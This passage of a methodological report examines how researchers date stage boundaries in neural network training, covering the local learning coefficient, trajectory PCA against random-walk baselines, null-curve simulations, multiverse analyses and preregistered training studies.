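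They count this in favour of the LLC. The steepest directions dominate both Hessian measures, so the measures can miss changes in the many flatter directions. A Hessian also can't distinguish w⁴ from w⁶ at zero, because both have a second derivative of zero there, whereas the LLC is 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶.

A sceptic could use the same result against the stages, since a change large enough to start a new stage might be expected to show up in two measures of the same loss landscape. Placing boundaries at the turning points of the curvature would also divide LR2 in two, because the curvature rose during the first part of LR2 and began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising.

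The loss clearly shows two of the four boundaries, but the Hessian measures show only one, so they miss at least one that is visible in the loss. Their failure to show a boundary is therefore not strong evidence that it is absent. But the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000 still need support from something other than the LLC.

### Support from trajectory PCA

The first version of the paper used a second method to corroborate the boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, which turned the run into a path through a high-dimensional space. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the path varies most, and plotted the smoothed path along the first three directions.

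They looked in these plots for cusps, where the path suddenly turns, and vertices, where it briefly behaves as if orbiting a fixed point. When every pair of directions showed one of these features at the same step, with a common point at the cusp or at the centre of the orbit, they called it a "form". They counted a form near the end of a stage as further evidence for the boundary.

In the language model, the forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700 were within 8% of the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The other two boundaries had no form. In the regression model, the first version lists one form beside each of the first four stages:

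| Boundary at the end of the stage | Form | Form divided by boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 40,000 | 34,500 | 0.86 |
| 126,000 | 106,100 | 0.84 |
| 320,000 | 168,900 | 0.53 |

Hoogland and colleagues matched the first three forms to boundaries. Whether the forms corroborate those boundaries depends on the tolerance. None of the four is within 10% of its boundary, two are within 20%, and three are within a factor of two. The last form is closer to the boundary at 126,000 than to the one at 320,000. Without a tolerance fixed beforehand, "near the end of a stage" could mean any of these distances. The later version of the paper bases its boundaries on the LLC and does not rely on trajectory PCA.

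### Regular curves from a random walk

Another problem with using PCA as evidence is that it produces regular curves even when a path has no stages. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied paths in which every step goes in a random direction. When the space has far more dimensions than the path has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so the distance between two points depends only on how many steps separate them.

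PCA describes such a path mainly by its slowest variation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that, for a long walk of n steps, the position along component k and that component's share of the variance are

$$x_k(t)\propto\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),\qquad \rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first component moves steadily from one end to the other, while the second moves out and comes back, turning halfway through the walk. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola. The third component turns at one third and two thirds of the walk. An analyst who did not know the data came from this walk could easily mistake these three turns for stage boundaries. In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formulas almost perfectly.

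The shares of variance in Hoogland and colleagues' first version are not far from those of a random walk:

| Path | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |

The table shows that a few components can account for most of the variance without any simple underlying structure. Training can produce similar shares without being a random walk. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, its training path resembled a random walk with a steady drift in one direction.

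The forms are harder to dismiss than the shares of variance. Halfway through an ideal random walk, the plots of the first component against the second and of the second against the third each have a vertex, but the plot of the first against the third does not, so the midpoint fails the requirement that a feature appear in every plot at once. Real paths also have drift, noise and smoothing, so the right control is to search for forms in simulated walks with the same checkpoints, drift and smoothing.

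Later work by some of the same researchers treats PCA more cautiously. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn that turning points in these plots are not necessarily meaningful and need independent support. They trained regression transformers on different numbers of fixed rules. With an intermediate number, the network first approached a method that works for any rule, then turned towards one specialised for the rules it had seen. They trusted the turn in the PCA plot because the loss on new rules switched from falling to rising at about the same time.

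Their comparison across networks is also stronger evidence than a single path. As the number of rules increased towards a threshold, the path bent further towards the general method, which a random walk would not produce. But checkpoint spacing still mattered. Logarithmic spacing gave roughly the same picture as their full set of 2,203 checkpoints, while even spacing gave a noticeably different one.

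Carroll and colleagues also used the LLC more conservatively, estimating it only for fully trained networks. The specialised method became more complex as the number of rules grew. It became more complex than the general method at about the number of rules where networks began to adopt the general method temporarily. This supports an explanation based on a trade-off between loss and complexity, without relying on estimates made during training.

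### Complexity as a prediction in reinforcement learning

The LLC is more convincing when it has to agree with stages that someone defined without it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* does this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The study defines three main phases by behaviour:

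1. The mouse moves up or left at random, with equal probability.
2. It heads for the top-left region and passes through the cheese if that is on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese, wherever it is.

A checkpoint belongs to a phase if the distance between its behaviour and that phase's description is at most 15% of the maximum possible. The LLC rose at each transition, as the theory predicted. Across 25 seeds with the same settings, the LLC estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases.

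Hoogland and colleagues put stage boundaries on the plateaus of the LLC, so each stage contains a period of change. In the gridworld, each plateau in performance is a phase, and the boundary comes at the rapid change between plateaus. The two methods would therefore divide the same staircase-shaped curve in different places.

In the gridworld, the estimated LLC gradually declined in every run during the third phase, although the behaviour hardly changed. Placing stage boundaries at turning points in the LLC could therefore produce one where the mouse does nothing new. The decline may reflect a real simplification inside the network, but that would not make it a new stage of behaviour.

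The study tested whether the LLC only gives the same information as the regret, which is the gap between the mouse's score and the best possible one. The average LLC and regret in the three phases do not lie on a straight line (p = 0.0001), so the relationship is not linear, though the test leaves open a nonlinear one.

All three phases appeared in 23 of the 25 runs, but the researchers chose the settings to maximise the share of runs with two transitions, so this rate doesn't generalise to other settings. They tried twelve combinations of settings. The second phase never appeared at two of them, and at another it appeared only in some runs.

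The study also reports what happens when the 15% threshold changes, giving more information about a tolerance than most studies of stages do. Between 8% and 16%, the typical gap between the starts of the second and third phases stays within 25% of its original length. The gap between the starts of the first and second phases is more sensitive, growing by up to 43%. Above 16% the method detects the second phase too early, and below 5% it finds no phases.

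Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened, as Barez and colleagues note. The gridworld study does offer a formula that someone could test in advance, though it uses the training settings rather than the LLC. It puts the time from the first phase to the second at about

$$-180+688\,\alpha+15\,h \text{ gradient steps}$$

where α is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and h measures how far ahead the mouse values rewards. The fit is very close (R² = 0.993), but it describes runs that had already finished. For an untried combination such as α = 0.55 and h = 40, it gives about 800 steps, which a researcher could write down before starting the run.

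## Testing whether the stages could come from chance or from one setting

All the methods described so far can return stage boundaries from a curve that has no stages. An analyst can check the boundaries in three ways: run the same analysis on curves without stages (null curves), change the analysis settings, and compare the boundaries with measurements that were not used to find them. The null curves come first because the other two checks are hardly worth doing if the analysis finds just as many stages in null curves as in the real run.

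### Null curves

A null curve is a real or simulated curve known to have no stages. To simulate null curves that resemble a particular run:

1. Fit a smooth curve, such as an exponential or a power law, to the real measurements.
2. Estimate the size of the noise, and the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, from what the smooth curve leaves over.
3. Generate 1,000 new curves at the same checkpoints by adding fresh noise with those properties to the smooth curve.
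4. Run the whole pipeline on each one, including the smoothing and any rule for discarding weak boundaries.
5. Count the boundaries, and record where they fall.

Suppose the real run gave four boundaries. If 300 of the 1,000 null curves also give four or more, the result is unremarkable. If only nine do, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.01.

Simulation can also be more accurate than theory. In *Detecting A Single Change-point*, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022) compared thresholds for a change in mean with simulated ones and found that the standard large-sample formula set them roughly twice as high as they should have been. They also found that false change points bunch near the beginning and end of a series. An analyst who finds an early boundary should therefore check how often null curves produce one in the same region.

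The noise in the null curves should be about as correlated between checkpoints as the noise in real training curves. If the correlation is too low, the null curves show too few stage-like changes, and false stages pass the test. Too much correlation makes real changes harder to detect.

An analyst can measure this loss of power by adding a jump of known size to each null curve and counting how often the pipeline finds it. The same test shows how much the pipeline overestimates the jumps it finds. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz put a jump of half a standard deviation in the middle of 100 points. Their test had about a 50% chance of detecting it, and when it did, the estimated jump was on average 62% too large, because the test mostly detects jumps that noise has enlarged. With 400 points, the average overestimate was 7%. A weak transition will therefore usually look smaller in a replicate than in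 the run where someone discovered it.

Climate researchers ran a similar check on "regime shifts", sudden switches between stable states that some had seen in North Pacific surface temperatures. In *Red noise and regime shifts*, Rudnick and Davis (2003) generated random series with the same frequency content as the temperature record. They found that correlated noise with constant statistics was as plausible an explanation as regime shifts. The same method works for a training curve once the analyst has removed the trend.

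Researchers can also simulate the weights themselves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a random walk in which every step also pulls the weights a fixed fraction α of the way back to a minimum. The walk starts at the minimum, so there is nothing to learn, and its rule never changes. Yet they describe "two distinct phases" in which the distance from the start first grows with the square root of the number of steps and then levels off. With α = 0.001, the distance reaches 90% of its final value by about step 830. An analyst who plotted the distance could easily declare an exploratory stage followed by a stable one.

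### A smooth rival for the vocabulary spurt

The analyst can also compare the stages directly with a rival explanation, the smooth curve behind the null curves. A precedent from developmental psychology is the "vocabulary spurt", which textbooks describe as a switch to much faster word learning once toddlers know about 50 words. Some psychologists took the spurt as evidence of a mental change, such as the insight that everything has a name.

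Researchers usually dated the spurt to when a child crossed a threshold, such as ten new words in two and a half weeks. But a child who will know 60,000 words by age 18 must cross any such threshold at some point, whether learning speeds up suddenly or gradually.

Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, fitted a logistic curve and a quadratic to each child's rate of word learning. The logistic curve rises from a low level to a high one around an inflection point, while the quadratic can speed up but has no inflection point. Both have three parameters, so neither had an advantage in flexibility. The fitting software returned an inflection point for every child, including children whose data the quadratic fitted better, so an inflection point alone was not evidence of a spurt. A child counted as having a spurt only if the inflection point fell between 20 and 90 words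 and the data were at least 100 times as probable under the logistic curve as under the quadratic.

| Children | Spurts by this test | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from a new study of twins | 4 | 1 |
| 17 from an earlier study | 1 | 1 |
| 1 from a published diary | 0 | 0 |
| All 38 | 5 (13%) | 2 |

The earlier study used a threshold and found spurts in 13 of its 18 children. A good fit to a logistic curve was not enough to show a spurt. For one of those children, the logistic curve explained 99.4% of the variance, but the quadratic explained 99.8%.

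Ganger and Brent's data show no clear evidence of a spurt in most children, which is a weaker claim than their conclusion that most children do not have one. Their test required strong evidence for the logistic curve but none for the quadratic, and some children had too few measurements for either curve to fit decisively better. The five positive cases are also uncertain. In the twin data, Ganger and Brent averaged the rate over nine words at a time, then calculated the likelihood ratio as if neighbouring values were independent. If the smoothed data contain only a ninth as many independent values, a ratio of 100 shrinks to about 1.7.

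Moore and ten Bosch (2009), in *Modelling vocabulary growth from birth to young adulthood*, later found that a single growth function adequately described data from almost 1,800 children. This favours the gradual account, although a curve for many children together can hide spurts that come at different ages. Researchers still date the spurt with logistic curves. *Testing theories of the vocabulary spurt with monolingual and bilingual infants* fitted one to each of 45 infants and used its midpoint as the date of the spurt. This method gives every infant a date but doesn't test whether there was a spurt.

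For a training run, the analyst can fit both the staged model and the smooth model to every null curve, then count how often the staged model fits better by at least as much as it did on the real data. This accounts for the correlated noise that makes an ordinary likelihood ratio test unreliable.

Showing that a staged model fits better than one smooth curve doesn't rule out other smooth curves, and it gives no information about the network's mechanism. The test can also miss a real jump if the smooth curve is too flexible. A curve with enough adjustable pieces will reproduce the jump, so every null curve generated from it will contain the jump too. Choosing a smooth curve with about as many parameters as the staged model, as Ganger and Brent did, reduces this risk.

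### Seventy-two analyses of one run

A boundary that passes the comparison with null curves may still depend on one setting. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tracks how strongly one direction of change dominates the others during training, and tests whether this measure moves before or after the validation loss. The loss moves first with a window of 10, but the measure moves first with a window of 20, so anyone who had tried only one window would have reported a clear order.

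Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reporting all the results. They reanalysed a study claiming that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Researchers could reasonably define the fertile days in five ways and single status in three, and they had further options for estimating cycles and excluding participants. Only 7 of the 120 consistent combinations gave a significant result, about as many as would be expected if there were no effect.

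In the study's second sample, 88 of 210 combinations were significant. A grid of all the p-values showed that significance depended mostly on the definition of fertile days and the classification of women who were dating one partner. Resolving this requires a better questionnaire and a better theory, because further analysis could not establish what "dating" had meant to the participants.

For a training run, suppose someone claims a boundary at step 4,000. An analyst could vary four choices:

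- **Metric:** loss, exact-match accuracy, the LLC or the size of the weights.
- **Smoothing:** none, or a moving average over 5 or 20 checkpoints.
- **Time axis:** linear or logarithmic.
- **Tolerance:** a detected boundary counts if it lies within 10% of step 4,000, within 20%, or within a factor of two.

That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 analyses. The table shows invented results, with six curves for each metric.

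| Metric | Within 10% | Within 20% | Within a factor of two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| Exact match | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 |
| LLC | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| Size of weights | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 18 |
| All | 7 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 32 of 72 |

The boundary appears in 44% of the analyses overall, including all of those that use exact match but only 26% of those that use the other three metrics. It most likely comes from exact match's all-or-nothing scoring. The total alone would be misleading, so the analyst should also report the share for each option. The analyst should report the tolerances separately, because any boundary that falls within 10% also falls within 20%.

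The total is also easy to manipulate. Adding three more all-or-nothing metrics that behave like exact match would raise it from 44% to 68%. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, therefore admit only analyses that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. They applied this rule to a disputed finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 reasonable analyses, most pointed in the claimed direction, but only 37 of those results were statistically significant.

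Simonsohn and colleagues also test all the analyses together. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any real link between names and deaths, and rerun every analysis. Repeating this many times shows what results the full set gives when there is no effect. For a training run, the equivalent is to run all 72 analyses on each simulated null run and count how often at least 32 of them find a boundary near step 4,000. Simulation is needed because shuffling the checkpoints would destroy the trend and the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints. The simulation has to generate the four metrics together, since they come from one network and their noise may be related.

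Without this comparison, the share does not measure how likely the stage is to be real. All 72 analyses use the same run, so a chance fluctuation can appear in every one. A straight line cut into stages would also pass many sweeps. A low share is ambiguous too, because heavy smoothing can erase a short but real transition.

### A threshold that nobody varied

*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) shows how much can depend on one number, in this case a 5% threshold. The study fine-tuned image classifiers with 18, 50 and 101 layers on four benchmarks, in 75 runs of 50 epochs each. Every five epochs, it measured class separability, the share of the variation in a layer's activity that lies between classes of image rather than within them. It counted a "phase transition" whenever separability in any of four parts of the network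 had changed by more than 5% of its starting value since the last measurement. Networks with more transitions were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and −0.87 on CIFAR-100.

This schedule allows nine or ten comparisons per run. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer network averaged 8.7 transitions over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so seven runs must have had nine transitions and three must have had eight. The network therefore crossed the threshold at almost every comparison, which looks more like continuous change than a series of separate events. If separability doubled at a steady rate over the run, it would change by 10% of its starting value every five epochs, and every measurement would count as a transition.

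Noise could add more transitions, because each measurement uses a random sample of 1,000 training images. If the resulting error were independent in each of the four parts, with a standard deviation of 2% of the starting value, noise alone would produce about 2.5 transitions in nine comparisons. With a standard deviation of 4%, it would produce 7.6. Repeating the measurement several times at one checkpoint would show how large the error is.

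Jithendrakumar says that the study did not include a full threshold sweep and that its files lack the separability curves needed to do one afterwards. The study instead reports rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the runs and were also strong, at −0.78 and −0.75. Any other threshold that kept the runs in the same order would therefore lead to the same conclusion.

This is correct, but another threshold might change the order. Suppose separability changes by 6% in each of run A's nine intervals, while in run B it changes by 2% in eight intervals and 40% in the ninth. With a 5% threshold, A has nine transitions and B has one. With a 10% threshold, A has none and B still has one, so the order reverses. With a 1% threshold, both have nine. Jithendrakumar acknowledges that the substitute is weaker than a sweep, and proposes to save the curves in future and try five thresholds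 from 2% to 10%.

A sweep would not show what the correlation between transitions and accuracy means, because the number of layers affects both. When Jithendrakumar treated the three networks as separate categories, the correlations shrank to +0.04 on CIFAR-10 and −0.26 on CIFAR-100, and neither was significant. A milder correction, which assumes depth has a linear effect, left a significant correlation on CIFAR-100 (−0.69) but not on CIFAR-10. Jithendrakumar claims an effect beyond depth only for CIFAR-100 and only under the milder correction.

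### How often unrelated measures agree

Researchers often support a boundary by pointing to another measure that changes at about the same time. The strength of this evidence depends on how easily the match could happen by chance.

Suppose a run has four boundaries, and a turning point in another measure counts as agreeing if it lies within 20% of one of them. Each boundary b then covers the range from 0.8b to 1.2b. On a logarithmic axis this range has the same width wherever b lies:

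$$\log_{10}\frac{1.2}{0.8}\approx 0.176 \text{ decades}$$

If the ranges do not overlap, the four together cover 0.704 decades, or 23% of an axis that runs for three decades. An unrelated measure whose one turning point could fall anywhere on that axis has a 23% chance of agreeing. With ten such measures, the chance that at least one agrees is

$$1-(1-0.235)^{10}\approx 0.93$$

So a researcher who examines ten measures and reports the one that matches has almost no evidence against chance. Tightening the tolerance to 10% only lowers the chance of at least one match to 71%. The number of measures that agree is the better test. Five or more of the ten would agree by chance about 6% of the time, and six or more about 1.4% of the time. If each measure had several turning points, even more of them would have to agree.

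The calculation assumes that the measures are independent, but measures from the same run seldom are. A simple alternative is to slide all four boundaries along the axis together, wrapping around at the end, and count the matches at each position. The turning points stay fixed, which preserves any clustering among them. If many positions give as many matches as the original one, the agreement is weak evidence for the stages.

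Measures may change together far more often than chance predicts because engineers cut the learning rate, which affects many measures at once. Disagreement between measures does not rule out a stage, since in grokking the network develops a general method thousands of epochs before the test loss drops. Before looking at the data, the analyst should therefore specify which measure should change and how long after the boundary.

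### Do the dates of the two-phase split coincide?

Many papers report that training splits into an early, unstable phase and a later, stable one. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, sort this literature by the type of measure:

| Type of measure | Example of the reported change |
|---|---|
| Gradients | The network's response to training examples changes quickly, then slowly |
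| Curvature | The sharpest curvature of the loss grows, then fluctuates around a threshold |
| Path through weight space | Two copies separated early end in different valleys of the loss; copies separated late share one |
| Behaviour | Bad training data does permanent damage early on, but reversible damage later |

The survey reports a variety of changes but gives no dates for them, so a reader cannot tell whether they happen together. The word "early" is too loose to show that they do, because the first tenth of a run takes up two of the three decades on a logarithmic axis. Four unrelated turning points placed at random on that axis would all fall in that tenth about 20% of the time.

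Zhou and colleagues' own experiments do point to specific training steps. They trained two identical copies of an image classifier on the same examples in the same order, changed one copy's weights slightly at a chosen step, and compared the copies later. For the network VGG-16, the copies' weights differed most in direction at step 2,500. A barrier of high loss formed between the copies only if the change was made at or before that step and the copies were compared after it. The share of test images on which the copies disagreed followed a similar pattern.

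Those three measures agree closely, but all of them compare the same pairs of networks. If the weights of two copies have diverged enough to put them in different valleys, we would expect their answers to differ too. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes the network's output on others, provides a more independent check. Zhou and colleagues calculated it along a single undisturbed run. For a second network, ResNet-20, they place both the kernel's transition and the change of direction at around 100 to 500 steps. That range covers 0.7 decades, so on a three-decade axis an unrelated turning point would fall inside it 23% of the time. They judged the match from plots and set no tolerance for how close the two had to be.

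The boundary comes 5 to 25 times later in VGG-16 than in ResNet-20, although both networks trained on the same images with the same schedule. Different networks need not change at the same step, but this means that a two-phase split in one network doesn't show when another will change, and papers that used different networks cannot corroborate each other's boundaries.

The experiments with disturbed copies are the best evidence for a real difference between early and late training. In the random walk with a constant pull, a small disturbance shrinks no matter when it happens, so this walk cannot reproduce the early sensitivity. But the sensitivity might fade gradually. To show a sharp boundary, researchers would need to disturb copies at closely spaced steps and compare the results with a smooth decline.

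Chance could more easily produce the evidence for the later phase. Zhou and colleagues found that the kernel's distance from a reference point first rises and then stays nearly constant, and they infer that the network has entered a narrow cone of possible functions. A kernel that wandered randomly around a fixed average would show the same pattern. They also found that networks performed worse when the kernel was frozen earlier, which is evidence that the later changes are useful. This counts against purely random wandering, but it doesn't show when a phase began.

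Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Point-weighting Curriculum Learning*, cite the split as the inspiration for a training method that favours easy examples in the early phase and hard ones later. Their method places a run in the early phase while hard examples carry more than half of the total weight, and in the later phase once they carry less. The other cutoffs they tried typically made the networks perform worse, which is a good reason to use one half in this method. But a cutoff on a falling quantity will divide even a perfectly gradual run in two. To connect their cutoff with the earlier evidence, they would have to disturb copies of their own networks on either side of it and see whether sensitivity to the disturbance changes there.

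## Fixing the analysis in advance: preregistration

Analysts usually generate null curves and run multiverse analyses after seeing the training run. Preregistration requires them to record a dated plan before seeing it, so they cannot choose a detector or tolerance to suit the bend in a particular curve.

### What a registration should contain

Suppose a researcher notices that a small network's test loss stays high for a while, drops near step 10,000 and then stays low. A registration of that claim could look like this:

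| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Test loss on a fixed set of 5,000 examples |
| Checkpoints | Every 100 steps up to step 30,000, all kept |
| Time axis | Logarithm of the training step |
| Smoothing | None |
| Detector | Least-squares fit of an S-shaped (logistic) curve; the boundary is its midpoint |
| Number and order of stages | Two: high loss, then low loss |
| Window for the boundary | Steps 8,000 to 12,000 |
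| Smooth rival | Exponential decay from the first step |
| Seeds | Three for the pilot, ten new ones for the test |
| Failure | Fewer than nine of the ten boundaries in the window |

The researcher also has to decide which runs count. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) trained 1,000 networks on one task, and 177 of them generalised. It kept the 105 that had a long plateau followed by a fast rise, from 55% to 75% test accuracy in under 1,000 steps. This was reasonable for studying the effects of disturbing a run around a clear transition. But these 105 runs can't show how often grokking is sudden, because they were chosen for having a sudden rise. In a test of a stage claim, a run with no boundary should count as a failure.

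The plan should cover hardware and storage too. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) recommends fixing and reporting the device and the number of processor threads, which can change whether an individual run groks even when the overall rate stays the same. In *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a registered study of 32 language-model runs, each run wrote 191 checkpoints but kept only five, so nobody can use the weights to date a change more precisely than the gaps between those five.

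### Three pilot seeds and ten new ones

The researcher can freely try different metrics and detectors on the three pilot seeds, then freezes every setting, registers the plan, and trains ten networks with new seeds. Suppose the pilot boundaries fall at steps 9,300, 10,100 and 10,600. Their mean is 10,000, and a window of 20% on either side gives the range of 8,000 to 12,000 in the table.

Three runs are enough to debug a detector but not to choose the width of the window. The standard deviation of the pilot boundaries is 6.6% of the mean, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 41%. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) provides further evidence from similar networks. In ten grokking configurations with five seeds each, the standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of the mean, and 18% in the worst case.

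The table below gives the chance that a real transition passes the test. The calculation assumes normally distributed boundaries and allows for error in the pilot mean.

| Spread between seeds | Window | Chance that at least nine of ten fall inside |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | ±20% | 95% |
| 18% | ±20% | 13% |
| 18% | ±45% | 95% |

With a spread of 18%, most real transitions would fall outside the original window. The wider window would include them, but it runs from step 5,500 to step 14,500, so it is a much weaker prediction. Even nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval.

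Sometimes it is better to predict a boundary relative to another event. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, studied when a transformer's weight matrices become simpler, as measured by effective rank (roughly, how many independent directions a matrix uses). The networks grokked anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000, so no narrow window of training steps could have covered every run. But effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after grokking, whenever grokking occurred. Mehendale and Chopra defined this timing measure on 15 seeds, then trained 15 more and found the same pattern.

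The researcher should not be able to choose favourable seeds either. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of a legal text classifier, used a fixed formula to generate its 18 test seeds from the digital fingerprint of an earlier registration, and excluded every seed that had already been used.

### Why nine out of ten is not enough

A smooth curve can pass this test as easily as a real transition. The exponential decay from earlier in the report, e^(−t/τ), has no stages, but if τ varies by 8% between seeds, it passes about 95% of the time. Changing τ shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic time axis without changing its shape, so the fitted midpoint also varies by only about 8%. Passing on the ten new seeds therefore shows only that the detector's result is repeatable.

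One remedy is to register a maximum width for the transition as well as a date. For example, the researcher could require the loss to go from 10% to 90% of its total fall before the number of training steps has tripled. Exponential decay would fail this test on every seed, because the step count grows by a factor of 22 over that range.

The exponential, which the registration names as the smooth alternative to the S-curve, allows a more general check. The researcher runs the null-curve comparison from the previous section on each new seed. A seed passes if the S-curve's advantage over the exponential is larger than in 95% of the null curves. If the exponential were the right model, three or more of the ten seeds would pass only about 1% of the time. A claim that the transition happens in nearly every run should still require nine seeds to pass.

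A claim about mechanism needs its own registered prediction, because neither check tests such a claim. The prediction could state how much more disabling a particular component will reduce performance after the boundary than before it.

New seeds also leave all the other settings unchanged, so a stage can appear in every run and still depend on one of those settings. In a second network that Mehendale and Chopra studied, the effective rank fell late in training in all 15 runs, and they called this the fourth stage. They then continued three of the runs from step 20,000 with ε, a small constant in the optimiser that most people never adjust, set 100 times larger. The rank rose from 115.1 to 117.8, whereas with the original value it had fallen to 104.8.

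### Registered studies of training

Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* describes an event at the 2021 conference where authors submitted a protocol without results and ran the experiments only after reviewers had accepted it. It followed a small trial in computer vision in 2019 and a pilot at the 2020 conference. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argued for the same kind of review in natural language processing. However, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people also use "preregistration" for plans that no reviewer has seen.

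Preregistered studies of how networks change during training are still rare, and the most informative date from the second half of 2026. They register individual predictions rather than a full division of a training run into stages.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) comes closest to the pilot-and-confirm design. Howe wanted to predict when small transformers would learn to copy repeated text. In 30 calibration runs, a component that attends to the previous token typically formed 975 steps before copying passed a fixed threshold. Howe then froze the rule that copying will pass its threshold 825 to 1,125 steps after the component's score reaches 0.10.

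The prediction was right in all ten new runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. The registered pass mark for the first test was only seven out of ten, which a rule that is right half the time would have a 17% chance of reaching, but both results were well above seven.

Howe also trained networks that could not learn to copy, for instance because their text contained no repetition, which serve the same purpose as null curves. At first, the rule gave no false alarms on these networks. Howe then designed a language in which the previous-token component is useful for something other than copying and predicted that the rule would fail there. It gave false alarms in all ten runs where the network could not learn to copy.

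The delay did not stay fixed either. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the warning usually came after about 84% of the time to the event. Howe registered a new window based on that fraction, and it held in all five runs at a new learning rate. This is good evidence that the timing is predictable, but not that copying appears suddenly, because a gradual improvement also crosses a threshold at some point.

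A preregistered check can be too strict for a study to answer its question, as happened in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (Opus and Lu, 2026). Opus and Lu trained 64 networks to find out whether the pattern of similarities between networks' weights changes when they grok. Their registration required 32-bit and 64-bit calculations to agree to within one part in a million. Ordinary rounding error in a sum over 227,313 weights is about 57 times larger than that, so every pair of networks failed the check and the official result was "undetermined".

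Opus and Lu also made an error in their code for comparing two networks. It reordered the hidden units so that they matched, but moved the weights without the accompanying biases, so the reordered network computed something different from the original. They list seven deviations from their plan, including checkpoints saved up to 999 epochs late and several controls that they did not run, one of which was a calculation of statistical power. When they did that calculation afterwards, their main test had no power at any effect size they simulated. Running the full pipeline on pilot networks and simulated data before registering would have exposed the impossible tolerance and the lack of power.

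### The registration of Kou and colleagues

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to write "wait" before reconsidering a step, and concluded that the word nearly always comes from earlier training data. Before the main run, they fixed six hypotheses and, for each, a result that would count against it. For example, they predicted that "wait" would increasingly come at the start of a sentence. The prediction would fail if the correlation with the training step was below 0.5 in at least two of three series of checkpoints.

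Three of the six hypotheses failed. A fourth was inconclusive because neither of its outcome measures was reliable, and Kou and colleagues did not test the other two. They also did not apply the sequence of significance tests they had registered.

However, they formulated the first test of their main conclusion only after seeing some runs in which "wait" was absent, as they openly state. Before evaluating other developers' released models, they fixed a stricter rule. Under this rule, "wait" counts as nearly absent below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. A run counts against the conclusion if it starts below that level and ends at or above it, with a clear gap between the confidence intervals.

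After seeing the first results, but before re-evaluating any models, they added an exclusion rule because some models had scored far below their developers' published accuracy. The rule made little difference. With the exclusions, 17 of 18 runs support the conclusion, and without them, 22 of 23 do.

The cutoff mattered more for the one exception, which ended at 0.29 uses per 1,000 tokens. This exception counts against the conclusion under the 0.05 rule, but not under the earlier test, which allowed up to 0.5. Kou and colleagues report both results.

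They also registered one run of a 7-billion-parameter model as a replication before starting it. The final checkpoint never produced "wait" in 967,101 tokens. This run tested an advance prediction, though with only a single seed.

These records show that the theory behind the original hypotheses was poorly supported and that the main conclusion was developed during the study. Without the registration, the paper could have presented that conclusion as its original prediction.

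### Who keeps the dated record

Preregistration is only as convincing as the evidence for its date. Howe preregistered through public commits to a code repository. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" means that the researchers saved a file with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint in their own project. A fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed, but Chachamovits notes in *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (2026) that it can't show when someone wrote the file. The date on a commit normally comes from the author's own computer.

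An outside registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) solves this problem by adding its own date. *TypedCSIP* used it, as did *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), whose design also ensured that the test seeds could not exist before the registration.

### Predictions before large runs

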